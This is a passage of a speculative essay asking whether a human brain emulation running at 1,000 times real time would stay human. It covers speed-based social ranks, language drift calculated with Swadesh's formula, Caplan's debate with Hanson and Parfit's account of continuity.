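These replies seem good enough for a life of a few centuries. By 80, most people have explored only a small fraction of what might interest them, and they have forgotten much of what they have done. Williams might answer that forgetting is only a slower way of becoming someone else. The replies are less convincing for an endless life, but running faster wouldn't make her life endless. An emulation running at 1,000 times real time on hardware that lasts ten years gets at most 10,000 subjective years, and she can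 stop or slow down before then.

Speed does make one kind of boredom more likely, because new things from outside would reach her at a thousandth of the usual rate. If her favourite novelist brings out a book every two years, she waits 2,000 subjective years for the next one. Novelists running at her speed could write at her pace, so company would help here too.

### Ranks by speed

Hanson expects a whole society of ems running at different speeds, in which speed would determine rank. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that faster ems would tend to be richer, win arguments and fill the top jobs, so others would look up to them. A fast boss could own a large part of her firm. When two ems of different speeds met, the slower one would find it harder to hide her feelings. Hanson thinks subordinates might even have to let their superiors inspect the hardware that produces their emotional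 expressions, while bosses kept theirs private.

Politics would also change. Hanson thinks giving every em one vote would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by speed. If votes were proportional to speed, a thousand ems running at 1,000 times real time would have as many votes as a million people at ordinary speed.

He also describes how differently the fastest and slowest ems would see their surroundings. To a fast em, almost everything outside seems as fixed as granite, and she has to look for the few places where anything can change. A slow em seems to live among buzzing insects and has to be careful where she puts her fingers. Both have the same kind of mind. People today also see the world differently depending on their position in it, and most farming societies had rigid classes, so a society that ranked people by speed could be unpleasant without being inhuman.

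Friendships across ranks would suffer if the ranks ran at different speeds. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* imagines a couple in which the man takes a job at 10,000 times human speed, while the woman's employer runs her at 100 times and won't pay for more. He now lives through more than three months for each of her days. Alexander's solution is for her to let him run a fast copy of her when he is lonely. The copy would keep him company but do nothing for the slower original.

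A reader of Hanson's post complained that this sounded like a rat race, and wondered whether people who felt obliged to sleep and relax at high speed might have lost something important. Under a uniform speedup, their rest would be the same, except that it would no longer include the outside world, since a weekend that takes three physical minutes is too short to visit anyone who lives more slowly.

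### Cultures that drift apart

Hanson expects cultures at different speeds to differ so much that visiting another speed would be an exotic holiday. Isolation and time have always made cultures diverge. A thousand years separate modern English from the language of *Beowulf*, and a community running at 1,000 times real time would live through as many years in one calendar year.

Linguists once tried to put a number on this kind of drift. In the 1950s Morris Swadesh estimated that languages keep about 86 per cent of their most basic words, such as "hand" and "water", per thousand years. If two groups start with the same language, run at speed factors s₁ and s₂ and stop talking to each other, then after t physical years they share a proportion of

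0.86^((s₁ + s₂)t / 1000)

After five calendar years, a community running at 1,000 times real time would share about 47 per cent of its basic words with ordinary people. Two separate communities at that speed would share only about 22 per cent with each other, because both vocabularies would have changed.

Later linguists found that the rate varies too much between languages for Swadesh's method to date anything reliably. Ems' language would also probably change more slowly than the formula implies, because many of the original speakers would still be alive, children would be rare, and everyone would have recordings. A community that kept reading messages from ordinary people might keep their language for practical reasons, as scholars kept Latin. Values are harder to preserve this way, since people can still understand an old book after they stop agreeing with it.

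The economist Bryan Caplan worries about what the drift would mean for ordinary humans. Hanson hopes that ems would leave them in peace because both groups would rely on the same laws and institutions. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan replies that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. His calculation assumes about a hundred generations a year, each deciding more or less independently. Ems who lived for centuries would have fewer generations, and a tradition of respecting property might grow stronger with age. Hanson answers that he is offering less reassurance than Caplan thinks, and that he can say little about what follows the em era.

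Caplan also objects to the premise, arguing on Econlib that Hanson's whole book tacitly assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me". He thinks an agnostic author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, whereas Hanson gives them about 2 per cent. This is a fair complaint about Hanson's emphasis, but it concerns whether an emulation is a person at all, which would be just as doubtful if the emulation ran at real time.

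Alexander's doubts are about forecasting. To show how well people can foresee the future, Hanson cites 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. Alexander checked them and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Hanson claims only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held. His account of ranks and cultures is best read as a set of plausible pressures on a fast society, some of which would probably turn out to be weak.

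### Four standards for staying human

Whether she would still be human by the end depends on what "human" means. People who discuss the question tend to use one of four standards.

| Standard | What 1,000 times real time does to it |
|---|---|
| Her mind works by the same mechanisms | Nothing, if the speedup is uniform |
| She has motives that people can recognise | Little directly, but very long lives are untested |
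| She is continuous with the original person | Nothing per subjective year, a great deal per calendar year |
| She can live among ordinary people | Prevents it while she is running fast |

The first standard is the easiest to meet. Her brain changes state by the same rules at any speed, so by this standard she is as human at a million times real time as she is in real time.

Emulations could have recognisably human motives and still be unusual as a group. In the *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that ems will feel pride, shame, hope and tiredness much as we do, and that nearly all of them will be near the range of human variation. But he expects most to be copies of about a thousand people, whom employers chose for their ability, drive and devotion to work. These traits would be common because of selection and copying, so running an emulation of an idle person faster would not make it any more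 driven.

History gives some reason to think the person would stay recognizably human. People began farming about 10,000 years ago, a span an emulation at this speed would live through in a decade. Customs have changed enormously since then, but we can still understand early farmers' love, envy and grief. However, each generation began with newborn children, whose brains developed much as their ancestors' had. A single mind living through the whole period would not start over in this way, so its motives could change more than a culture's have.

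The most useful account of continuity is Derek Parfit's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many memories, intentions, beliefs and traits as carry over from one day to the next in an ordinary life. A later person is continuous with an earlier one if a chain of strongly connected days joins them, even if the two have very little in common. An emulation who ran for 500 subjective years would easily be continuous with the person who began the run, since every day would follow normally from the last.

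Her husband might not find this much comfort. He said goodbye to her six months ago and now meets someone who remembers their wedding about as well as he remembers being a baby. If what matters to him is direct connection rather than the chain, then he has lost her by her running so fast, although she lost nothing on any particular day. An archive copy could bring back the woman he knew. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save one every five subjective minutes, and that they might use old copies to replace versions of themselves who had become depressed or lovesick. Replacing her with the copy would erase 500 years of her life, while running both would leave two women with a claim to the marriage.

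The ability to live among ordinary people is the standard that speed threatens most directly. She can meet it whenever she likes by slowing to real time, but she comes back older. If she spends a fraction p of each physical day at speed factor s and the rest at real time, then in each physical year she lives through

1 + p(s − 1)

subjective years. At 1,000 times real time, one fast hour a day adds up to about 43 years of life per year. Even one fast hour a week comes to nearly seven. If she and her husband were both 35 when she took up the habit, she would have 70 years of experience behind her when he turned 40.
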